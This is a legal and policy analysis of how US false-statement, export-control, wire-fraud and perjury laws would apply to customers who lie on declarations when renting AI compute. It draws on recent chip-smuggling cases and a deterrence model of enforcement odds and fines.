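Only the director of the robotics laboratory lied in the chain of declarations from the laboratory to the chip exporter. The director gave the false form to a private company in Lisbon and never dealt with an American official. No US statute seems to deal specifically with lies about rented compute, so a prosecutor would have to use general laws on false statements, export controls, fraud or perjury. These laws differ in whom the lie has to reach and in whether a true but misleading answer can be an offence.

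### False statements in federal matters

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement, or to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", in any matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the U.S. federal government. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism.

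The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, which guides federal tax prosecutors, lists what the government must prove:

- The defendant made a statement or used a document.
- It was false or fraudulent.
- It was material, meaning roughly that it could have influenced a decision.
- The defendant acted knowingly and willfully.
- The statement concerned an activity within the jurisdiction of the federal agency to which it was addressed.

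The signer doesn't have to be under oath, and no other law has to require the statement. A court can fine an individual up to $250,000 and a company up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more. If the Lisbon company made $2 million by secretly reselling its eight weeks of rented compute, the fine could reach $4 million.

The requirement of federal jurisdiction is the main obstacle to prosecuting false declarations in compute rentals. A lie to BIS clearly meets it, but a lie on a provider's own form that stays in the provider's files probably does not.

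A lie told to a private company can still be a federal offence if the company passes it on to a federal agency. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), an employee of a defence contractor lied on a security questionnaire that he gave to his employer, which sent it to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew a federal agency was involved.

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips creates a similar path to liability, because it requires the exporter to give BIS a list of certain remote users. If a customer in Shenzhen lies to its cloud company about who will use the chips, and the exporter innocently repeats the lie to BIS, the exporter's honesty would not protect the customer, because 18 U.S.C. § 2 treats a person who willfully causes someone else to commit an offence as if they had committed it themselves.

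Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misrepresentation and omission of facts*, a false statement in an arms export document automatically counts as made within a federal agency's jurisdiction for the purposes of § 1001. The equivalent paragraph of the EAR has no such provision, which leaves more room for argument about jurisdiction. BIS could add one if it ever requires compute customers to sign a standard form.

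### Misrepresentation under the export rules

That paragraph is § 764.2(g), which appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*. It forbids anyone to make a "false or misleading" statement or certification, or to conceal a material fact, either directly to a US agency or "indirectly through any other person". The statement must also have one of three connections to export controls:

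- an investigation or other action subject to the EAR
- the preparation or use of an export control document, such as a license application, or of a report under the EAR
- an export, reexport, in-country transfer or other activity subject to the EAR.

The laboratory's lie has the last of these connections because the Finnish data center ordered new chips to fill the contract. It is less clear whether the lie reached an American agency. If the exporter told the government in its shipping declaration that it needed no license, a prosecutor could argue that the laboratory had misled the government through a chain of honest companies. If the exporter only kept the data center's form in its own compliance file, the argument is weaker.

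If the laboratory had rented chips already in a data center in Texas, nobody would have exported or transferred anything. Unless the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, a lie to the Texan provider might not be connected to any activity subject to the EAR, in which case § 764.2(g) would not apply.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties*. The dollar figure is as of January 2025 and is adjusted each year for inflation. Twice the value of the Lisbon company's $10.8 million rental would be about $21.6 million. BIS might argue that the relevant transaction was the sale of the chips. If 4,000 chips cost $30,000 each, the maximum would be $240 million.

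Each false statement can be a separate violation. A notice in the Federal Register (2002) lists 37 misrepresentations by Thane-Coat, one for each export whose papers gave a false end use. The company's pipe-coating materials went to Libya. At the current fixed maximum penalty per violation, 37 violations would total about $13.9 million. A compute customer that signed a false declaration every month for a year could be charged with twelve violations.

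Lying to investigators about an earlier false document is also a violation. The Federal Register's *Manoj Bhayana, Respondent; Final Decision and Order* (2011) concerns graphite sold with a certificate that gave false specifications on another company's letterhead. Bhayana lied to federal agents about the certificate and later admitted in a signed statement that he had lied. The order treats these lies as a violation of § 764.2(g).

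BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in American exports or receiving them. This could hurt a company that depends on American chips more than a fine would.

A willful violation is a crime under the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4819, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The same maximum applies to attempts and conspiracies, so a customer can commit the crime even if the provider detects the lie and refuses the rental.

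### Wire fraud when the provider loses no money

A customer who lies to rent compute usually still pays the bill, and the provider may profit. Until recently, several federal appeals courts would have considered this a strong defence against a charge of wire fraud. Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and it carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

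One of those decisions, *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), involved false end-use statements. Werner Bruchhausen's companies bought American technology after assuring manufacturers that it would stay in the United States, then smuggled it to the Soviet bloc. The Ninth Circuit overturned his wire fraud convictions. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the court held that their interest in where the goods ended up was not property.

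In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that fraud does not require the victim to lose money. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. To win them, he promised to buy about $6.4 million in supplies from a business that qualified under a federal program for disadvantaged owners. That business only passed invoices and payments along, for a fee. The company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. Kousisis argued that Pennsylvania had got what it paid for because the painting was satisfactory.

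In *Kousisis v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the defendant's conviction, holding that someone who uses a material lie to induce a victim to hand over money or property can be guilty of wire fraud even without seeking to cause an economic loss. The opinion lists *Bruchhausen* among the decisions that took the opposite view. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the victim's injury is having spent money in reliance on lies.

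A prosecutor could now argue that someone who buys chips with a false end-user statement has obtained property by fraud, even if the buyer paid full price. In a rental, the provider keeps the chips, so the prosecutor would also have to show that temporary use of them counts as property. A bare-metal rental gives the customer exclusive use of physical machines for a time, much like a crane lease. This looks like a traditional property interest, but *Kousisis* did not involve rented computing power, and a defendant would probably contest this.

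The prosecutor would also have to allege that the customer tricked the provider out of the use of its machines. Alleging only that the customer hid their purpose would not be enough, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that depriving someone of information they need to make a business decision is not property fraud.

Wire fraud can cover a lie that never reaches a federal agency, which is where § 1001 is weakest. It works less well for lies to the government. The *Kousisis* opinion explains that tricking a government into issuing a gaming license interferes with its power to regulate but does not take its property. The same reasoning presumably applies to a BIS export license.

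### Declarations under penalty of perjury

A provider might have customers sign "under penalty of perjury" to make its form more frightening, but the phrase has less legal force than it appears to.

The general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1621, makes it a crime to willfully state something material that one does not believe to be true, either under oath or in certain unsworn written declarations. The maximum sentence is five years. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1746, a written declaration made "under penalty of perjury" can replace an oath when federal law requires or permits a sworn statement on the matter. A private company cannot meet that condition by printing the phrase on its own form, so a false answer on the form would normally not be federal perjury. BIS could give the phrase legal effect by adopting a rule that requires or permits a sworn declaration.

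Perjury is also harder to prove than a false statement under § 1001. The *Criminal Tax Manual* notes that one witness's uncorroborated oath is generally not enough to prove that sworn testimony was false, while a single witness can be enough under § 1001.

| Offence | When a lie told to a private provider counts | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | When it concerns a federal matter, most clearly if the provider passes it to an agency | Knowing and willful | 5 years (8 if terrorism is involved) |
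| Misrepresentation, EAR § 764.2(g) | When it reaches an agency indirectly and has one of the listed connections to export controls | None stated for a civil penalty | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value per violation (2025 figure), and loss of export privileges |
| Export control crime, 50 U.S.C. § 4819 | As for § 764.2(g), or as part of another export violation | Willful | 20 years and $1 million |
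| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. § 1343 | When the customer uses it to obtain property | Intent to defraud | 20 years |
| Perjury, 18 U.S.C. § 1621 | Only if federal law requires or permits a sworn statement | Willful, without believing the statement | 5 years |

Prosecutors can also charge a conspiracy and use the form as evidence, without having to show that a particular form was an illegal false statement. The men in the Georgia chip case allegedly gave two signed certifications to a private seller, and the US Department of Justice charged them with conspiring to commit smuggling and export control violations. In the Super Micro case, the department lists three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, with a maximum of 20 years in prison, and conspiracies to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, with a maximum of five years each.

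### Answers that are true but misleading

Suppose a form asks the Lisbon company who will use the chips, and the company answers, "Our engineering team." Its engineers will log in for an hour to set up the machines, but the robotics laboratory will use them for the next eight weeks.

The leading case on answers like this is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer testifying in bankruptcy proceedings, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true, but he had also had a personal account for nearly five years. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads by what it implies, and that it was up to the lawyer to ask again.

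Courts have extended this defence to § 1001, though narrowly. The *Criminal Tax Manual* cites a woman who truthfully denied having been convicted of several listed offences, although she had been convicted of a similar one. An appeals court reversed her conviction for making a false statement. The defence fails if an answer to an ambiguous question is true on one reading but false on another. It also failed for a man who identified a woman in a photograph by an alias she had adopted, but did not give her real name or say that she was his sister. A company that names its client's front company as the end user would take a similar risk.

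In *Bronston*, the Court also suggested in a footnote that fraud might deserve stricter treatment, because a fraudster usually chooses which facts to present. A customer who fills in a blank box on a compute form has the same freedom. A provider can reduce that freedom by asking the customer to list every person or company that will log in, instead of asking who will use the machines.

The Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) distinguished false statements from misleading ones more clearly. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed an invoice and told the company collecting the debt that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. Prosecutors charged him under 18 U.S.C. § 1014, which prohibits false statements made to influence certain financial institutions and agencies. The lower courts upheld his conviction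 because they read the statute as also covering misleading statements.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute contains the word "false" and not "misleading". For example, a surgeon who has done a hundred operations may mislead a patient by saying so if 99 of the earlier patients died, but the statement is not false. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether a reasonable jury could have found Thompson's statements false in context.

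Context can make a literally true answer false. In a concurring opinion, Justice Samuel Alito imagines a child who has eaten twelve cookies. When her mother asks whether she ate them all, she says, "I ate three." Her answer is false because, in that context, it means she ate only three. The Lisbon company's answer about its engineering team could be false for the same reason if the form clearly asked for all users.

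*Thompson* interprets § 1014, so its effect on other statutes depends on their wording:

- **Section 1001** also refers to false statements but adds "fictitious, or fraudulent". In Federal Tax Crimes' *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (2025), the lawyer Jack Townsend suspects that *Thompson* makes the literal-truth defence slightly easier to accept in these cases.
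- **EAR § 764.2(g)** prohibits statements that are "false or misleading". The reasoning in *Thompson* therefore supports applying it to literally true answers that deceive.
- **Wire fraud** requires deception by "false or fraudulent pretenses, representations, or promises". Half-truths have long counted as fraud in some settings, and the footnote in *Bronston* points the same way.
- **Perjury** remains subject to *Bronston* itself.

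Prosecutors might try to avoid the problem by charging concealment under § 1001. They would then have to prove that the customer had a legal duty to disclose the missing fact. The *Criminal Tax Manual* explains that such a duty comes from federal statutes, regulations or government forms, so a question on a provider's own form would probably not create one.

### What the signer knew and intended

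An honest mistake is not a crime under any of these statutes. If the Lisbon company's chief executive signed because the sales manager had lied about the resale, the chief executive made a false statement without knowing it was false. A prosecutor would need evidence that the chief executive did know, or would have to charge the sales manager.

Criminal law treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who received an email about the resale and then told staff to stop sending such emails would risk conviction. A nominee director who signs whatever documents arrive may be harder to convict, since carelessness alone is not enough.

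Willfulness usually requires that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that they knew which law it broke. Someone who signs an export declaration might know that a Chinese company will get the chips but sincerely believe this is legal. The rules have changed several times in a few years, so some jurors might accept this defence.

In the Georgia case, Stanley Zheng allegedly told Matthew Kelly to remove China from a draft message, explaining that mentioning it would draw the US government's attention to an embargo violation. If a jury believes he wrote this, he can hardly argue that he thought the sales were lawful.

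A form can provide weaker evidence of the same kind. It could state above the signature that certain customers and uses require a US license, so that the signer could not easily claim ignorance. Two sentences in plain language would probably be more useful here than a page of citations.

BIS has less to prove in civil cases. Section 764.2(g) does not mention knowledge or willfulness, and in 1993 a federal appeals court allowed the Commerce Department to impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving knowledge. BIS could probably take the same position on a false certification. An officer who signs honestly but without checking may therefore risk a civil penalty, although good faith could reduce it.

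### Whether the lie mattered

Under § 1001, a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision of the agency it concerns, or could have influenced it, even if the agency didn't believe the statement. A wrong fax number would not be material, but a false answer about a parent company in Shanghai usually would be, because the answer can determine whether someone needs a license.

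The materiality standard for wire fraud is less settled. Kousisis proposed the traditional test, under which a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it or the defendant knew that the recipient would. The government proposed a stricter test that requires the lie to go to the essence of the bargain. The Supreme Court did not choose between them because Kousisis had not contested that his lies were material.

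A compute customer's lie about its purpose would probably meet the traditional test if the provider refuses customers with certain purposes. Under the stricter test, the customer could argue that the bargain was to exchange money for computing time and that the declaration was only a formality.

Justice Clarence Thomas's concurring opinion gives this defence some support. He doubted that a promise about suppliers was material to a contract for repairing bridges. He cited an earlier case in which the Court rejected the idea that a health contractor automatically commits fraud by using foreign staplers when its contract requires American ones. He also considered it relevant whether a customer tends to enforce a term and whether it keeps paying when it knows of violations.

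A provider's conduct can strengthen or weaken a future prosecution. If its contract bars certain uses and it ends rentals when it discovers them, it has good evidence that purpose matters to it. But if it keeps renting to several tenants after learning that they lied, the next tenant can argue that the provider didn't care what purpose was declared.

In § 764.2(g), the word "material" applies to facts that someone falsifies or conceals, but it does not appear in the ban on false or misleading statements and certifications. On a literal reading, BIS would not have to prove that a false certification was material, though a trivial error would be a poor reason to bring a case.

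### Promises about future use

A declaration signed before a rental describes future use. If the Lisbon company writes on 1 March that it will train a customer-service model and trains something else in April, its statement was not necessarily false. Alito notes in *Thompson* that some federal judges instruct juries in § 1014 cases that a statement is false if it was "untrue when made". Under that test, whether the declaration was false depends on what the company intended on 1 March.

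A customer's intention is a fact, so the customer can lie about it. To prove such a lie, the prosecutor has to show that the customer already had a different plan when it signed the declaration. Direct evidence could include a resale contract signed before the declaration or a message telling an engineer which purpose to put on the form. Without such evidence, the prosecutor can use timing. A customer that starts a different training run ten minutes after receiving its login credentials probably did not change its mind in that time, but one that switches in the sixth week may well have.

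The wire fraud statute explicitly covers false promises. In *Kousisis*, the Supreme Court treated as misrepresentations both the painters' false statements about where they planned to get their supplies and their later false statements about where they had got them. The later statements are easier to disprove because they concern past events. A second declaration at the end of a rental, about how the compute was used, would give prosecutors the same advantage.

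Under § 764.2(g)(2) of the EAR, all statements and certifications are "deemed to be continuing in effect". Anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing of any change of material fact or intention, immediately after receiving information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to the change.

If this duty applies, a company whose declaration was true when signed can still violate the EAR later. Suppose the Lisbon company truthfully certifies to BIS that it will not resell its time, then decides in the fourth week to sell the remaining four weeks to the laboratory. The company violates the EAR if it does not report the new plan, and prosecutors could treat a willful failure to report as a crime. A charge of concealment under § 1001 also requires a legal duty to disclose, which the regulation might create.

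The duty is less certain for a customer that has only signed a provider's form. The customer may not know that its answers affect anyone's export obligations and may never have heard of BIS. The provider's contract can require the customer to report changes to the provider, but failing to do so is normally a breach of contract, not a crime.

The contract can make prosecution easier by requiring regular confirmation. Suppose the Lisbon company has to certify every two weeks that nobody outside the company has used the machines. If it resells its time in the fourth week and still signs the next certification, it makes a new false statement about the past. A prosecutor then doesn't need to prove what the company intended on 1 March.

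### Three wordings compared

The exemption for recommender systems is a good test of how wording affects a prosecution. Take the Chinese online retailer's Japanese subsidiary, which wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Osaka. The data center is ordering the chips from an American exporter, which needs a license unless they are for a commercial recommender. Suppose the data center accepts one of these declarations:

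- **General:** "AI research and development."
- **Recommender:** "Training a commercial recommender system for our own use."
- **Itemized:** The retailer will train one model, which ranks products for shoppers on its own website. The training will use at most 10²⁴ operations over eight weeks from 1 March. No other company will use the chips or benefit from the work, and only the subsidiary and its parent will receive the weights. The retailer will report any change within two working days.

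The table shows which lies would make each declaration false. A prosecutor would still have to prove the other elements of an offence.

| What the retailer does | General | Recommender | Itemized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from the start to train a language model | Not false | False | False |
| Plans to train a recommender on 300 chips and a language model on the other 1,700 | Not false | Arguably false in context | False |
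| Has already agreed to resell half its time | Probably not false | False | False |
| Has already promised a copy of the weights to a robotics company | Not false | Arguable, because the retailer will also use the model | False |
| Plans only to run a finished chatbot for its customers | Arguable | False | False |
| Decides in the sixth week to train a language model | Not false | Not false when signed | Not false when signed, but breaks the promise to report |

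The general declaration of AI research and development would be almost useless to a prosecutor. It can cover a language model, a recommender or a missile-guidance system, so the retailer could defend it as literally true for nearly any training run. It would be false if the retailer planned to mine cryptocurrency, but that is of little interest to export control authorities. Its materiality is also doubtful, because it does not help anyone decide whether the exporter needs a license. BIS might still call it misleading under § 764.2(g) if the data center had specifically asked about recommenders, although a provider that accepts such a general answer to a specific question is mostly at fault.

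**The recommender declaration** contains three claims that can be false: the retailer will train a model, the model is a recommender, and the work is for the retailer's own use. The claim about the type of model is clearly material, since the exemption depends on it. If that claim is false, it would also help prove willfulness, because a retailer that misuses the exemption's wording probably knows why it matters.

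Its main weakness is ambiguity. If the retailer adapts a language model to recommend products, its engineers may honestly call the result a recommender. "Our own use" might include use by the retailer's Chinese parent or by merchants who sell on its website. A jury could decide what the retailer meant, but the prosecutor would have to exclude an innocent reading beyond a reasonable doubt. A provider could avoid some of these disputes by defining its terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), for instance, defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using algorithms to evaluate and improve its outputs. This seems broad enough to include fine-tuning, which a customer might otherwise leave out.

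If the retailer declares the recommender it trains on 300 chips but omits the language model it trains on 1,700, its declaration is literally true but incomplete. Under § 1001, the prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that the declaration implied there was no other model, while under § 764.2(g) it would be enough that the declaration was misleading.

The itemized declaration makes more lies provable and leaves less room for innocent interpretations. It states that there is only one model, which removes the argument about the 1,700 chips. It also names who will receive the weights, so it covers the deal with the robotics company, which the recommender declaration might not cover.

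The limit on operations can also help reveal a lie about the type of model. If a traditional recommender reaches only 10 percent of the chips' peak speed, training it on 2,000 H100s for eight weeks takes just under 10²⁴ operations. A language model running at 40 percent of peak speed would pass that limit in about 15 days. The excess alone would not prove that the retailer lied on 1 March, since it may have underestimated the work. But if it said nothing after day 15, it broke its promise to report the change, and an innocent explanation would be less convincing.

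More detailed declarations can also contain more honest errors. Training runs crash, start late and need more computation than engineers expected. A prosecutor who relied on a start date that was wrong by three days would have trouble showing that the error was material or that anyone had lied. The form could reduce this problem by separating estimates, such as dates and the number of operations, from present facts, such as existing contracts and promises to share the weights. The signer could then give the estimates in good faith and certify the facts without qualification.

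Even with the itemized declaration, it is unclear which offence the retailer committed. Because the data center is ordering chips from the United States, a knowingly false answer could support a charge under the export rules, or perhaps a wire fraud charge. Section 1001 would be a stronger option if the exporter had passed the declaration to BIS. If the retailer gave the same false answers to a provider whose chips were already in Texas, the November 2026 rule would apparently not require a license, and wire fraud might be the only one of these charges still available.

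## Whether the threat of prosecution deters false declarations

A false declaration can help a prosecutor even if nobody charges the signer with making it. It records what a named person claimed on a given date, so if other evidence shows that the person knew then that the claim was false, the declaration helps prove intent to deceive. But prosecutors can use it only after someone has discovered the lie. Whether the threat of prosecution deters customers from lying depends largely on how likely they think they are to be caught.

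### What a signature adds to a case

In the Georgia case, Tommy English certified in October 2023 that the servers he was ordering were not destined for China. When he emailed the seller about a compliance review in January, the seller replied that American companies were restricted from selling to businesses or end users headquartered in China, according to the US Department of Justice. In April he signed a certification for another order. If English argues at trial that he didn't realise the destination mattered, prosecutors can answer that he had signed two forms about it, the second after a written warning.

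A spoken assurance would be much weaker evidence than a written one. After two years, a salesperson might not remember who promised what, and the buyer could plausibly claim a misunderstanding.

However, the two certifications implicate only English, because Matthew Kelly and Stanley Zheng did not sign them. Prosecutors therefore rely on the men's private messages to show what Kelly and Zheng knew. In July 2023 Zheng wrote in their group chat about the chips' market value in China, which the department cites as evidence that all three knew where the servers would end up. English signed his first certification three months later, and the message makes it more damaging because he can less easily claim that his Thai customer deceived him.

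The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly helped produce false lease agreements suggesting that the buyer had enough data center space for its servers (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). The most direct evidence about China seems to be encrypted messages in which they allegedly discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Ting-Wei Sun also allegedly lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Lying to a federal officer is a very clear false-statement offence, but the original indictment contained only three counts, all for conspiracy.

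Greg Lui's case follows the same pattern. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that he and others allegedly submitted documents naming permissible users and destinations. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors may prefer such charges because an export control conspiracy carries a much longer maximum sentence than most false statements, and because a single count can cover dozens of documents. In these American cases, prosecutors find the false paperwork useful as evidence but don't depend on it.

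### Singapore's fraud charges

Prosecutors in Singapore have made the false statement the main charge. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud by false representation over servers that had gone from American suppliers to Singapore and then to Malaysia. A few days later the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said he did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. He said the investigation began with an anonymous tip and that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). According to Space Daily, the charge sheets did not mention Nvidia chips or China.

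Prosecutors could proceed without this information because they can prove that a company lied about being the end user without identifying the real one. They could not bring charges under American export rules because Singapore enforces only its own laws (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

The case has grown slowly, and four companies also faced charges in July 2026 (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Executives of one group, Aperia, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. In November 2026 a fifth person received 41 charges (Tan, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, 2026). The charges concern 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). The allegations remain unproved.

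One of these cases closely resembles a false declaration by a compute provider. Li Ming allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. He also allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, so Super Micro may have had a named person making the claim without knowing whom he really represented.

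Similarly, if the Lisbon company certified that nobody else would use the chips it rented, investigators could use its resale contract to prove that it had lied, without finding the model that the robotics laboratory trained.

### How likely punishment has to be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described crime as a gamble in which an offender weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by its probability. This gives a simple model of a false declaration. Let V be the value of the transaction, b the gain from lying as a fraction of V, and p the chance that the authorities catch the liar and collect the fine. If the fine is 2V, the highest civil penalty for most large transactions, lying does not pay when

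p × 2V > b × V, or p > b/2.

The Lisbon company's rental costs $10.8 million. If lying is worth 30 percent of that, or $3.24 million, a maximum fine of $21.6 million outweighs the gain only if the chance of paying it is more than 15 percent. If the authorities also confiscate the gain whenever they catch the company, the chance has to be more than about 13 percent.

Nobody knows what b usually is, and the smuggling cases suggest that it varies widely. Kelly's draft message to potential partners promised "millions of dollars in profits per order". If that meant $5 million on an order the size of English's first ($170 million), the profit would be about 3 percent. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors put the gains at roughly $287,000 per server, which would be 57 percent if each server cost $500,000. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese, British nationals offered millions to buy controlled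 goods for China* (2025), a defendant in a case about radar and other military goods allegedly boasted of charging "2-3 times original price", a markup of 100 to 200 percent.

The table gives the chance of punishment at which the expected fine equals the gain.

| Gain as a share of the transaction | Fine of twice the transaction | Fine equal to the transaction | Fine of half the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
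| 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 57% | 29% | 57% | Never |
| 150% | 75% | Never | Never |

A tenant's gain is harder to estimate than a smuggler's markup. It is how much more the computing is worth to the tenant than the best lawful alternative, such as slower Chinese chips. For a company that can't train a competitive model any other way, the gain could be several times the rent, in which case a fine of 2V would be too low to deter a false declaration.

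For very small rentals, the maximum fine is the fixed amount of about $374,000 per violation, rather than twice the transaction value. A group renting eight H100s for a week for $2,700 would risk a fine nearly 140 times its bill. In principle this is a powerful deterrent, but BIS is unlikely to investigate such a case.

### What the model leaves out

Violators do not usually pay the maximum fine. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, did pay the maximum of twice the value of its illegal shipments, or $252 million on $126 million. But BIS's penalty guidelines start at no more than half the transaction value when a company reports its own less serious violation. A deliberate lie would not normally qualify for that lower starting point, though a customer might still negotiate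 the fine down.

Punishment also comes late. If a fine arrives 29 months after the lie and the company discounts future costs by 20 percent a year, as a start-up short of cash might, the 15 percent threshold rises to about 23 percent. A shell company with $50,000 in the bank cannot pay a fine of $5 million or $20 million, so the larger fine deters it no more than the smaller one.

The threat of prison could deter a chief executive from making a false declaration even if the company stood to make money from it. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. This deterrent depends on the executive living or travelling where the authorities can make an arrest.

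A customer that depends on rented chips risks losing access to them as well as being fined. Suppose the Lisbon company expects $10 million in future profits that depend on rented compute, and would lose all of it if its provider and others refused to deal with it again. The threshold then falls from 15 to about 10 percent. A front company set up for one training run expects no such profits, so the risk of losing them does not deter it.

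The model fits state-backed customers worst. An intelligence service does not judge a training run by its profit, and an American court can rarely collect a fine from it. But it usually needs intermediaries, who do weigh profit against the risk of prison. Lui, for example, is facing trial in California, and an FBI official alleges that he sold servers to the Chinese government. Even if stronger enforcement never deters the final customer, it might persuade intermediaries to refuse such work or charge more for it.

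### Why the chance of discovery matters more than the maximum sentence

In Becker's model, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. Most research on crime suggests that people respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much better evidence that a high chance of being caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. One explanation is that people who expect to get away with an offence give little thought to its maximum penalty.

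Tax returns are a closer comparison than street crime, since a taxpayer, like a compute customer, signs a statement that the authorities might not check. Henrik Kleven and four colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority audited a random half of them. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers and banks had reported separately, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The next year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters increased self-reported income, and those that described the audit as certain had a larger effect than those that gave a 50 percent chance.

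By analogy, a customer has little reason to lie about the number of chips it uses, because the provider's records would contradict it. A declaration of who will receive the model is more like self-reported income, which is harder to check. A credible threat to check contracts and payments might therefore encourage honesty more than a longer warning about prison. The threat may work less well on compute customers than on Danish taxpayers, who live under the authority that audits them and cannot easily start again under another name.

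Evidence on companies supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime and found that a single measure, such as a legal penalty, generally had little reliable effect, while combinations, such as inspections and penalties, worked better.

Making punishment more certain does not always work. A probation program in Hawaii that responded to every violation with a few days in jail reported large falls in drug use and new arrests. A later trial in four other states found little or no benefit. The research supports checking more declarations, but because none of it concerns export controls, it can't be used to predict how many false declarations this would prevent.

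### How many people enforce the rules

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million in fiscal year 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Kessler, who heads BIS and was asking a House committee for more money, said that the unit's officials had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He requested $301 million and 669 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65.

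Congress's audit office, GAO, found that funded positions across BIS rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. The new request would roughly double the enforcement unit. Even if that doubled the chance of catching a false declaration from 1 to 2 percent, the chance would still be far below the 15 percent in the example.

Penalties have grown much faster than staff. Kessler told the committee that penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that many companies had previously treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". His recent examples include the Applied Materials settlement, a $95 million administrative penalty on Cadence and $36 million in penalties on Bosch. These are large, established exporters that can pay. The higher totals should worry similar companies, but are poor evidence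 that a newly founded customer who signs a false form will be fined.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told another committee that more agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). One settlement the size of Applied Materials' would cover the extra $179 million requested for enforcement. But income from fines is an awkward measure of success because it would fall if the agents deterred violations. Judging BIS by that income could also encourage it to pursue solvent exporters instead of front companies.

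The gap between an alleged lie and the first charges is often around two years.

| Alleged false statement | Date | First charges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English's first certification | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| English's second certification | April 2024 | March 2026 | 23 months |
| Li's claims to Super Micro | November 2023 | February 2025 | 15 months |
| Lui's end-user documents | 2023–2024 | September 2026 | At least 21 months |
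| Sun's answers to the inspector | December 2025 | March 2026 | 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because the wider scheme allegedly began around October 2023. A lawyer quoted by Gerut expects most current investigations to take years, so providers need to keep declarations for years too. The EAR generally requires exporters to keep records for five years, but the 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have required only two years after an account closed. If English had rented his chips for eight weeks and then closed the account, the proposal would have let the provider destroy his first form before prosecutors filed their complaint.

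Some defendants never appear in court. Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager in Taiwan, was still at large when Sun pleaded guilty, and the head of Flying Tiger is a fugitive. In the Georgia and Super Micro cases, prosecutors charged people who allegedly arranged the purchases but announced no charges against the buyers in China. In a rental, the buyer may be the person who signs the declaration, and a signer who stays in China runs little risk of an American prison sentence.

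### Penalties that need no conviction

BIS can act against people it cannot put on trial. It can add a company to the Entity List if a committee of officials from several departments has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A declaration may be especially useful here because the committee can consider specific facts such as a clear contradiction between a customer's signed answer and its payment records.

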